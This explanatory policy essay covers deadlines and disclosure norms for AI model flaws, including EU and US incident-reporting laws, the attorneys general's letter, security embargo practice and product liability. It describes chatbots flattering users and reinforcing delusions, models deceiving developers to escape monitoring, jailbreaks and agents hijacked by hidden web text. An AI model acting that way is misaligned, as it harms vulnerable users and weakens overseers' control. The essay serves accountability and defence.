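Article 73 of the EU's AI Act gives the provider of a high-risk system up to 15 days after learning of a serious incident to tell the national authority. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption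 of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law.

The EU AI Act's "high-risk" category covers listed uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, and AI in certain regulated products. It doesn't include ordinary chatbots, even those that talk to people in crisis every day. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses.

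The AI Act separately requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents "without undue delay", whatever the model is used for. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports. Signatories send a first report within 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, including mental health. They send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

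The reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. A reasonable suspicion that the developer's model caused the harm is enough to trigger a report. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

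New York's RAISE Act is nearly identical in scope to California's law but sets a shorter deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators got the period cut to 72 hours. They also broadened what triggers a report. California's law and Hochul's proposal required one only when an incident had definitely taken place, while New York also requires one when there is a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026) shows that the final amendments became law on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

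The difference in what starts the deadlines may matter more than the difference in their length. A developer that must report within 15 days of confirming an incident can take months to confirm it. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours can also start when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. That is close to the standard for credible notice, which also requires less than proof.

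The act covers a much narrower range of incidents: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that increases catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York and California define catastrophic risk in the same way, so New York's act shares SB 53's threshold of more than 50 victims, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that encourages a psychotic user probably doesn't count as a loss of control, because it is continuing the text agreeably, as it does in every other conversation, and the developer can still switch it off.

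Members of the public may report critical safety incidents to the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and the office will publish anonymized totals once a year from 2028. A developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Injured people cannot sue under the act.

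California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, but none of its deadlines depend on notice of a flaw. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators to maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm and, if they know a user is a minor, to remind that user at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That count would not include a case where a chatbot spent three weeks persuading someone that they were a prophet but never mentioned suicide.

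### Images, consumer products and vehicles

A short containment deadline needs a notice that can be checked quickly and a remedy that is simple to apply, as the US Take It Down Act shows. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove a sexual image published without the subject's consent within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The request must be signed, identify the image, give its location and include a good-faith statement that the subject did not consent. The platform can check most of this quickly and then delete the file, whereas a developer can't remove a model's tendency to agree with paranoid users by deleting a file.

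The reporting deadline in American consumer product law starts running earlier than the deadline in any of the AI laws. Under section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must immediately tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission when it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product contains a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. The commission's rules define "immediately" as within 24 hours, but a company that is unsure whether it must report may investigate first, ordinarily for no more than ten working days. It is doubtful that the act applies to a chatbot, because it defines a consumer product as an "article", and a service reached through a website isn't obviously one.

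Carmakers must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days of determining that a defect affects safety. They must notify owners within 60 days of that report, even if no repair is ready. Vehicle law also sets a deadline for the repair itself, which is rare. If a dealer hasn't adequately fixed a recalled car within 60 days of the owner bringing it in, the law presumes that the repair has taken too long. This deadline works because the manufacturer has already designed the repair and the dealer only has to carry it out.

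The table compares these rules. The last column assumes that a general-purpose chatbot has reinforced an adult's false belief over a long conversation.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Length | Recipient | Would a validation spiral start it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | First attempt to contact the vendor | 45 days | Public | No, unless it involves an exploitable weakness |
| Project Zero | Report to the vendor | 90 days, plus up to 30 for installation; shorter under the November 2026 policy | Public | No |
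| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Awareness of active exploitation or a severe security incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | National response team and ENISA; affected users | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Awareness of a serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringement | National authority | Not for an ordinary chatbot |
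| EU Code of Practice | Awareness that the model was involved in a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure | AI Office and national authorities | Yes, if serious harm to health followed |
| California SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority if danger is imminent | No |
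| California SB 243 | The calendar | Yearly from July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Determination or reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred | 72 hours; 24 for imminent danger | State AI office, or a suitable authority if danger is imminent | No |
| Take It Down Act | Valid request from the person shown or their representative | 48 hours | None: the platform removes the image | No |
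| Consumer Product Safety Act | Information suggesting a hazardous defect | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days of investigation | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Doubtful: a chatbot may not be a "product" |
| US vehicle safety law | Determination of a safety defect | 5 working days; owners within 60 days of the report | Highway safety regulator, then owners | No |

### The attorneys general's letter

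The most detailed attempt to set deadlines for model behavior is a letter that 42 attorneys general sent to 13 companies on December 9, 2025, which has no legal force of its own. Eight of the recipients were large technology companies or developers of general chatbots: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Apple and Perplexity AI. The other five, Character Technologies, Replika, Luka, Nomi AI and Chai AI, are known for companion chatbots. Pennsylvania's attorney general led the coalition, along with those of New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts. In August, 44 attorneys general had warned AI companies about child safety, but that letter contained no specific demands, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

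The December letter contained 16. It began with reports linking chatbots to at least six deaths and to poisonings, domestic violence and hospital stays for psychosis. It argued that some of the people harmed had not been vulnerable before. It then warned companies that they could be liable both for failing to test a model before release and for failing to take "appropriate remedial actions" afterward.

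The letter's most relevant demand on deadlines is that companies "develop and publish detection and response timelines" for sycophantic and delusional outputs. The letter's suggested timeline is "response within 24 hours for high-risk outputs". Each company would also keep a public log of incidents and its responses. After detecting such outputs, it would publish the specific changes it made to training data, fine-tuning and tests. It would also sort complaints about sycophancy into categories and publish summary statistics.

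The letter offers 24 hours as an example of what a company might adopt, not as a deadline for repair. It doesn't define "response" or "high-risk", or specify whether the time runs from a user's report or from the company's own detection. If "response" means an acknowledgement, any company with a support desk can manage it. If it means containment, 24 hours is ambitious but possible when the developer has a router or an earlier model ready, and if it means retraining, 24 hours is far too short.

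The letter also demands that companies notify users "promptly, clearly, and directly" if they were exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs. The idea is sensible, but the letter's definition makes it unworkable because it counts any false output as delusional. If a chatbot handled 100 million conversations a day and made a factual error in 2 percent of them, the company would have to consider two million notices a day. Users would soon ignore them. A duty to notify people whose long conversations had reinforced a dangerous belief would produce far fewer notices, and users would have reason to read them.

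The companies were also told to adopt "well-documented recall procedures with provable track records of success" and to recall products whose dangerous outputs they could not stem. A footnote cites the Consumer Product Safety Commission's recall checklist. No AI company has a long record of recalls, though OpenAI's withdrawal of the April 2025 update is at least one example. Other demands include permanent on-screen warnings, outside audits, named executives responsible for these outputs, and keeping safety decisions separate from revenue decisions.

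The letter gave the companies 38 days, until January 16, 2026, to confirm their commitment. Their first public reactions committed them to little. OpenAI told reporters that it was reviewing the letter and "shares their concerns", and was working to help ChatGPT recognize distress. Perplexity described itself as a leader in making AI more accurate. Microsoft, Google and Meta declined to comment, and the others did not immediately respond. It is unclear which companies, if any, gave the commitment by the deadline.

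The states did follow up, though on their own schedule. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 35 attorneys general sent xAI a letter on January 23 about sexual images made with its chatbot. In June, a group of 42 subpoenaed OpenAI for records, including some on sycophancy. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* describes the group as the same coalition.

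In October at least eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the complaints accuse ChatGPT of encouraging paranoia, among other harms. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Four of the states, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and West Virginia, had signed the December letter. That doesn't show that OpenAI's answer to the letter led to the lawsuits, which also concern AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. But treating the January 16 deadline as optional was riskier than the letter's polite ending suggested.

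### A report that arrives on Monday

Suppose a psychiatrist in Dublin writes to a chatbot's developer on Monday, January 11, 2027, when New York's act will be in force. The psychiatrist attaches transcripts of a patient's conversations with the chatbot, with the patient's permission. The model at first questioned the patient's belief that a neighbor was poisoning the water, but by the end of 400 messages it was helping the patient plan how to collect samples. The patient stopped drinking water and spent nine days in the hospital. The developer has signed the EU code, and its model falls in the EU's systemic-risk category.

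No law sets a date by which the developer must acknowledge the email or contain the behavior. If it followed CISA's advice for security reports, it would reply by Wednesday or Thursday. Under the most demanding reading of the attorneys general's example, it would have until Tuesday to contain the behavior. None of these rules would give it a deadline to repair the flaw.

One regulatory deadline does apply. Nine days in the hospital is very likely serious harm to health, and the transcripts give the developer good reason to suspect that its model contributed. If someone with the relevant responsibility reads the email on Monday, the first report to the AI Office is due by January 26. If the patient had died, it would be due by January 21. If the developer reports on January 26 and has not resolved the incident, it must send an update by February 23.

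Two details could weaken this deadline. First, it runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so if the email sits unread in a support queue until February 1, the developer might argue that it has until February 16. Counting from the email's arrival, as CERT/CC counts from its first contact attempt, would remove the incentive to delay reading it. Second, it can be hard to decide when an incident is "resolved". If retraining cuts the rate at which the model reinforces delusions from 1 percent to 0.35 percent, the developer might consider the incident resolved, but the psychiatrist could reasonably disagree.

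No deadline for public disclosure applies here. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline would fall on February 25, but it covers only vulnerabilities. The psychiatrist could publish at any time if the patient agreed, and so has more control than any regulator over when the public learns of the flaw.

The other deadlines in the table never start. The Cyber Resilience Act's deadline applies only if there is an attacker, and Article 73's only if the system is high-risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover a different kind of incident. They would not apply even if 51 patients of different psychiatrists had gone to the hospital, because the harm would not come from a single incident. SB 243 would count only a referral to a crisis service. If the patient lived in the United States and a court decided that a chatbot was a consumer product, the developer would have about two weeks to investigate and then a day to report,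 so its report would be due around January 27.

If the psychiatrist had written before the hospital stay, when the patient was frightened but still drinking, the email would have described a flaw and a hazard, in Longpre and colleagues' terms, but probably not yet a serious incident. The code sets no deadline until there is a serious incident, so the developer would have had none while it could still have kept the patient out of the hospital. Consumer product law avoids this gap by setting deadlines for defects that could cause injury. The AI laws mostly do not, which is the biggest weakness in the existing deadlines.

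### Fixed deadlines or deadlines set by severity

The main advantage of a fixed deadline is that anyone can check it. An outsider who knows that a report arrived on January 11 and that the limit is 45 days can work out that the deadline is February 25 without asking the developer. Nobody has to agree on how bad the flaw is, which matters for behavioral flaws because people disagree about them. For example, the clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only about three-quarters of the time.

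A single deadline for all flaws has the weakness of treating unequal harms equally. If a flaw seriously harms one person in every ten million conversations, and the product handles 100 million conversations a day, it harms ten people a day. Containing it in 3 days instead of 45 means 30 people are harmed rather than 450. A flaw that makes the model overpraise poems can wait for the next scheduled training run, and a 3-day limit on fixing it would only take engineers away from the more harmful flaw.

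A short, fixed deadline for repairs could also make them worse. Since retraining usually takes months, a developer given 45 days would be tempted to add a sentence to the system prompt and declare the flaw fixed.

Deadlines set by severity solve these problems, but if the developer rates the severity, it chooses its own deadline and has an obvious reason to rate a report as moderate. The EU code avoids this by basing deadlines on outcomes instead of predictions. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, and it is usually easy to establish whether someone died. However, the clock can't start until somebody has been hurt.

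Acknowledgement, containment and repair should probably have different kinds of deadlines. Acknowledging a report takes the same small effort every time, so a fixed limit of three business days seems fair. The deadline for containment should depend on severity. If a credible report describes a danger to someone's life or health, the developer should have perhaps 72 hours to decide on a temporary measure, starting when the report arrives, even if no one has been hurt yet. For repair, the developer could give the reporter a dated plan and an update every four weeks, as the code already requires for regulators. The developer would then have to explain any missed date, which is a more honest commitment than promising to finish retraining by day 45.

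It also makes sense to set a fixed date for telling the public that a report exists, as Project Zero does, because a bare notice doesn't depend on how the repair is going. The developer would publish the product's name, the general kind of behavior and the date of the report, and leave out anything that could identify the patient. If it received hundreds of similar reports, it could publish one entry for the pattern and keep a count of the reports.

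Someone still has to decide which reports describe a danger to life or health. One solution is to initially accept the description in any credible report, and let the developer lower the rating only by giving its reasons in writing. Some reporters will exaggerate, and the developer's staff will sometimes work weekends on false alarms. But the psychiatrist's email would get a decision by Thursday, and if the developer decided to do nothing, a regulator could later read its reasons.

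## Secrecy before repair and warnings to users

With the patient's permission, the psychiatrist in Dublin could publish the transcripts on the day of the report. Publishing a security vulnerability that early would break security custom, because attackers could exploit it before users can protect themselves. If a researcher posts the text that opens the accounting program's database, any thief can copy and use the text, while customers must wait for a patch and install it.

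An embargo therefore makes sense only if someone would exploit the flaw, the flaw is hard to find, and a repair is coming. Attackers learn little from the publication of a flaw they could easily find, and without a repair, silence only postpones the attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, also consider whether defenses exist and whether others would make the same discovery independently. They argue that publishing software vulnerabilities often helps defenders, but that the same may not hold for AI research. Their concern is research that people could misuse, so their warning applies more to jailbreaks than to flattery.

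### Four flaws compared

| Flaw | Attacker | Hard to find | Repair | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak that yields weapons information | Yes | Sometimes | Partial: a filter can block known prompts | The prompt and the reply |
| Agent hijacked by text on a web page | Yes | Sometimes | Partial | The hijacking text |
| Sycophantic update | Not needed | No | Days, if an earlier version is ready | Nothing |
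| Validation spiral | Not needed | Yes, within one conversation | Months, and partial | Private transcripts |

The case for secrecy is strongest for jailbreaks, because people at risk from a weapon can't protect themselves by learning that a chatbot explains how to build one. But the secret may not last. Longpre and colleagues observe that people post many jailbreaks on social media, partly because they can't find the right reporting channel.

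If hidden text on a web page can make an agent forward a user's email, the user can disconnect the agent from the email account until the developer fixes the flaw. To do this, the user needs to know which feature is unsafe, but not what the hidden text is.

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within a day of the April 2025 update, so withholding a warning could not have kept the flaw secret. A notice that weekend could have warned users to discount ChatGPT's enthusiasm when they asked it about decisions such as whether to quit a job.

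A validation spiral is harder to notice, but attackers gain little from knowing about it, and keeping it secret until it is repaired could leave users without a warning for months. Five months passed between the first worrying emails to OpenAI's executives and the release of GPT-5. If such a flaw harms ten people a day and a warning would spare one in five of them, warning users immediately would spare about 300 people over five months.

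The sycophantic update and the spiral both harmed ordinary users, who can act on a warning. Allan Brooks stopped believing in his discovery after he described it to a different chatbot as a hypothetical, and a developer could recommend that check to all its users.

Warning users probably won't be enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model of users who update their beliefs perfectly rationally. Telling these simulated users that the chatbot might be sycophantic made severe spirals less common but did not eliminate them.

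The earlier example shows one way this could happen. Three rounds of praise took a user from 10 to 75 percent sure of a supposed discovery. Suppose a warning persuades the user that praise is only 1.2 times as likely for a real discovery as for a mistaken one, instead of three times. If they treat each round as fresh evidence, three rounds then bring them to only 16 percent, but about 18 rounds still bring them to 75 percent. Real users may respond better or worse, especially if they are frightened or haven't slept. This is a reason to warn users early and repeat the warning during long conversations.

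### Whether publicity speeds up repairs

Publicizing a flaw can also push a company to fix it. Using vulnerability records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, 2010) estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For a vendor with a 1 percent chance of releasing a patch each day, that would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40.

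A reanalysis of their data only weakly supports this. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) concluded that patches took 35 percent longer when only the vendor knew of the flaw, or 63 percent longer in a revised model. But the first model's printed results seem to show the opposite, because the average effect of private disclosure was positive, which in this kind of model means that patches arrive sooner. The model also fit the data poorly.

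Better evidence comes from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors. In August 2010 it announced that it would publish vulnerabilities after about six months, whether or not a patch existed. McQueen, Wright and Wellman (2011), in *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?*, compared 56 vulnerabilities reported some months before the announcement with 81 reported just after it. The share that took more than six months fell from 51.8 to 25.9 percent, and the median time fell from 190 days to 118. However, 12 vulnerabilities in the later group became public without a patch, compared with one in the earlier group. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed to the change.

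Many vendors are slow to release patches even after a vulnerability is public. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a study of 3,094 vulnerabilities in which 26.4 percent still had no patch 30 days after disclosure. Installing patches takes more time. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) puts the median time to fix a critical vulnerability at 1,668 days and attributes the delay to developing and deploying patches.

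The effect of public pressure probably applies to model behavior too. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days of public ridicule, although that update was also unusually easy to reverse. These studies' estimates of the effect's size don't apply, because the studies count patches, and a developer under pressure can add a sentence to the system prompt and present that as a repair.

McQueen and colleagues found that the main drawback of publishing an unpatched vulnerability is the opportunity it gives attackers. This drawback is much smaller for an unrepaired tendency to flatter, because publishing it mostly gives users a reason to be careful.

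### How AI weakened the case for embargoes

Even for vulnerabilities, secrecy now protects users for less time than it used to. By 2026, many software maintainers doubted that an embargo could keep a flaw secret. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a discussion on the oss-security mailing list, Jeremy Stanley was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could trivially find any vulnerability a researcher had found with a language model, and to give up on embargoes for such vulnerabilities.

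The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, made it a rule that anyone who finds a bug with AI must treat it as public. Tarreau (2026) proposed this in *Documentation* because several researchers often find the same bug on the same day. A developer objected on the project's mailing list (LKML, *Documentation*) that anyone could always have searched open code for bugs, and that AI only makes them more noticeable, which doesn't justify immediate disclosure.

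The rule remained in place, with a compromise on details. Under the November revision, the repair and a description of the bug go through the public process, while the exploit details and the code that triggers the bug go privately to the maintainers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). The guide's reason is that keeping such a bug private "would protect nobody".

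A patch can also reveal the flaw it repairs. Silvanovich explains that attackers can now use language models to work out a vulnerability from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days Project Zero allowed for installing patches had created "a false sense of secrecy". The team dropped the extra days and will shorten its embargo to 30 days by 2028. Vendors had warned against shortening the embargo immediately, partly because they might then repair bugs with deadlines before more severe bugs.

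Anthropic reports that different parties now find the same bug more often, and it is also shortening its embargoes. Suppose attackers have a 0.1 percent chance each day of finding a bug independently. The chance that they won't find it during a 90-day embargo is then about 91 percent. If AI raises the daily chance of discovery to 2 percent, the chance that the bug stays secret falls to 16 percent for a 90-day embargo and 55 percent for a 30-day one.

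A long embargo on model behavior would therefore copy a practice that security researchers are abandoning, even though they face real attackers.

### Announcing a problem without its details

A developer can warn people about a flaw without explaining how to exploit it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

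The companies still gave defenders advice they could follow without knowing which older algorithm is weak. They supported the government's call to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards based on different mathematics, and promised to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

The lack of detail made the risk hard to judge. On December 2, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, in a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. The companies also didn't say whether the weaknesses affected the mathematics behind Bitcoin's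 signatures, so Bitcoin owners couldn't tell how worried to be.

Anthropic had been more open in July about attacks that threatened no system in use. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how to weaken the proposed signature scheme HAWK and a reduced version of a common cipher.

A notice about a hijacked agent could follow the December example by naming the unsafe feature and withholding the text. A notice about flattery would need to name the behavior, because someone who learns only that a chatbot has "a safety issue" has no reason to doubt its praise.

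### Objections to early warnings

Some warnings will be wrong. Cattell and colleagues accept that people affected by a biased model need to know about the bias so they can change how they use the model, but they warn that a damning report can reduce trust in a system that works. Warnings also take attention. If 100 million users each spend five seconds on a notice, they spend about 139,000 hours in total. After several false alarms, many will stop reading the notices.

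The developer can reduce this drawback by showing the notice mainly to people in long conversations and stating whether it has confirmed the flaw. It should also consider the harm a needless notice could do. Suggesting that someone check a grand discovery with a friend does little harm if it proves unnecessary, but a needless warning about medical answers could lead a patient to ignore good advice. The developer should therefore usually have stronger evidence before issuing a medical warning.

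Imitation is a more limited problem. Someone might use a warning to find a chatbot that confirms delusions, or to steer a vulnerable person to that chatbot. Leaving out the prompts and the content of the delusions reduces this risk, and anyone can find an agreeable chatbot without a warning. The objection to warning users is stronger for self-harm. If a model has been recommending a method, the notice should tell users not to follow the model's advice on self-harm, without naming the method.

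A competitor or a hostile campaign could also use reports to damage a company. Cattell and colleagues point out that outsiders often can't distinguish a biased report from a sound one. Publishing only credible reports would help. So would posting the developer's reply alongside them, which CERT/CC does when a vendor disputes a finding. A small developer could still lose customers before it shows that a report is wrong. That is a good reason to leave a mild, unconfirmed flaw out of public notices for a few weeks, but not to hide a danger to someone's life.

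The objection about users who have become attached to a chatbot is the hardest to answer. Some people felt they had lost a friend when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, and a notice that its warmth was partly a defect could hurt them too. A user who believes that people are watching them might take a personal warning as proof. Careful wording, such as describing what the model does without diagnosing the user, can help but may not prevent the distress. A developer should ask clinicians to review the wording and test it with volunteers, but it shouldn't delay a warning about a severe danger to find wording that upsets nobody.

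### What to tell users, and when

A useful warning names the product and the dates, describes the behavior in ordinary words, and suggests something the user can do immediately. For a validation spiral, it might read:

> Since March 3, our chatbot has sometimes agreed more and more strongly with mistaken beliefs during long conversations. If it has told you that you have made a major discovery or that people are watching you, we suggest talking to someone you trust before acting on it. You can also turn off memory and ask about the idea in a new conversation, as if it were someone else's. We are testing a repair and will post an update on April 2.

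The notice should also link to a reporting form that a person reads and, if anyone's safety is at risk, to crisis services. If the developer hasn't confirmed the flaw, the first sentence should make that clear.

The developer should show the notice inside the app, because few users read a company's blog. It should also post the notice publicly, since relatives may notice a spiral before the user does. Businesses that use the model through the API need a copy to pass on to their customers, who may not know whose model they are talking to. The attorneys general wanted companies to notify exposed users directly, which makes sense when the developer can reliably identify the affected conversations and its privacy rules allow the search.

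If a severe flaw can cause harm without an attacker, the developer should warn users when it decides to contain the flaw temporarily, without waiting for the repair. Even if it can withdraw the flawed update within a day, it should tell users afterward, because they may already have acted on the model's advice.

### Telling other developers

Longpre and colleagues found that organizations don't share the reports they receive by default, so someone who finds the same flaw in several companies' models has to notify each company. A worried parent can't be expected to know which models are alike. The developer that confirms the flaw is in a better position to pass the report on to other companies.

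As soon as a developer confirms a jailbreak or a way to hijack an agent, it should privately tell the makers of similar models and agree on a publication date with them. If it publishes first, attackers can try the method on the other models before those companies have prepared. Coordination can take longer when many companies are involved, and every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Project Zero grants rare exceptions to its deadlines, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, which affected processors from several manufacturers.

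Flattery and validation spirals don't need this private stage, so other developers can learn of them when users do. Those developers should also receive the test that revealed the behavior, such as a set of simulated users, along with the rate at which the model endorsed the simulated users' false beliefs. They can then test their own models without seeing anyone's private conversations. Companies whose apps run on the same model need to know immediately, because their apps almost certainly have the flaw too unless their own safeguards prevent it.

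Rival companies have already shared findings of this kind. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published safety tests of each other's models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated misuse. The companies arranged these tests in advance, so the exchange doesn't show that either would promptly warn the other after a user's complaint.

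## American liability for a flaw the developer knew about

American law sets no clear deadline for a developer to warn users that its chatbot feeds delusions or gives dangerous advice. But if the developer receives a credible report and does nothing, it may have to compensate people who are later harmed. How much the report matters in court depends on the legal claim.

Suppose that after an update in January, a chatbot starts telling people with epilepsy that they can stop taking their medication. In March a nurse emails the developer transcripts from three patients. The developer does nothing, and in June a fourth patient follows the advice, has a seizure and sues.

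The patient may want to prove that the developer had actual knowledge of the flaw, meaning it knew, or constructive knowledge, meaning the law treats it as having known because reasonable care would have revealed the flaw. If an engineer read the transcripts and confirmed the behavior in April, the developer had actual knowledge. If no one opened the email, the patient can still argue for constructive knowledge, because a careful company would have read it.

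### Where knowledge matters

Most of this law is state law, so the details vary. The table includes punitive damages, which are an extra award rather than a separate claim, because they depend heavily on what the developer knew.

| Claim or award | What the plaintiff must prove | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design, under strict liability | The product's design was defective and caused the harm | None |
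| Failure to warn | Ordinary users would not recognize the risk, the maker gave no adequate warning, and this caused the harm | The maker knew or could have known of the risk |
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care and broke it, which caused the harm | Constructive |
| Failure to warn after sale | A reasonable seller would have sent a warning, and its absence caused the harm | Constructive |
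| Deceptive practices | The company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly; private plaintiffs usually also prove causation and loss | Usually none, but it can affect penalties |
| Aiding and abetting | Someone else committed a wrong, and the defendant knew of it and gave substantial help | Actual |
| Punitive damages in California | Malice, oppression or fraud, by clear and convincing evidence | Usually actual |

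Under strict liability, a maker pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. The patient can prove a defect without the nurse's email, but the transcripts would help show that the flaw existed before June. If the developer still has its December version, which didn't give the advice, the patient can point to it as the alternative.

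A claim for failure to warn depends more on the email. Even under strict liability, California requires manufacturers to warn only of risks they knew about or could have discovered with the best scientific knowledge of the time. The nurse's transcripts show that the developer could have known about this risk by March.

In a negligence case, the jury compares the developer's conduct with what a reasonable developer would have done. A well-known test, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, weighs the cost of a precaution against the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose an investigation costs $45,000 and the flaw, if real, would cause $1.5 million in injuries. Before March, the developer might have put the chance of such a flaw at 1 percent, which makes the expected harm $15,000, and reasonably decided not to investigate. If the transcripts raise the chance to 50 percent,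 the expected harm is $750,000, and ignoring the email is careless.

Disclosure norms could affect liability even if no legislature adopts them. If most developers investigated reports like the nurse's within a week, the patient could cite that custom as evidence of what reasonable care requires. But custom isn't conclusive. In a 1932 case, Hand held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios even though the industry had no general custom of carrying them.

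### Warnings and recalls after sale

Section 10 of the Restatement covers risks that a seller learns of, or should learn of, after the sale. The seller must warn if four conditions hold:

- It knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people to warn, and can assume that they don't know of the risk.
- A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

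A chatbot's developer can put a notice in the app, so it will have trouble arguing that it couldn't reach its users. By contrast, someone who built a lathe forty years ago may have no idea who owns it now. Not every state recognizes a duty to warn users after a sale, however.

It is also unclear when a developer "sells" a hosted chatbot. If the sale took place when the patient first signed up, the patient must rely on section 10, because the nurse sent her March email after the sale. If the developer supplies the product again in each conversation, the email came before the June sale, and the ordinary duty to warn is enough.

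Section 11, on recalls, is narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order under a statute or regulation requires the recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. California juries can also find a maker negligent for failing to recall or modify a product when a reasonable maker would have done so.

The rule on careless recalls might apply to OpenAI's April 2025 rollback if a court considered a rollback a recall. Someone harmed in May could argue that the rollback was careless because, according to OpenAI's chief executive, the restored version was also too sycophantic. OpenAI could reply that it withdrew the worse version within days.

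### Penalties and punitive damages

If the developer advertised its chatbot as safe for health questions, the patient could bring a deceptive practices claim without showing that anyone at the company knew the claim was false. Knowledge can still increase what the company pays. Florida courts can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation of the state's consumer law. A violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive, so running the same advertisement after March would be hard to defend.

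Punitive damages require much stronger evidence. In California, malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. A corporation is liable for punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent committed or approved the conduct, or kept on an employee they knew was unfit, in conscious disregard of the danger. If a support worker forgot the nurse's email, the patient could probably recover medical costs but not punitive damages. If an executive read it and kept the update because it increased usage, the patient would have a much better case for both.

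### How a support email becomes the company's knowledge

Under general agency law, a message counts as notice to a company if it reaches someone who has, or reasonably appears to have, authority to receive it. A message sent to a support address that the company publishes for complaints clearly counts. What employees learn also counts as the company's knowledge if it matters to their work. California's Civil Code similarly treats a company as having notice of whatever its agents know and should, with ordinary care, pass on. The company therefore has notice once a support agent reads the nurse's email, even if the agent doesn't forward it.

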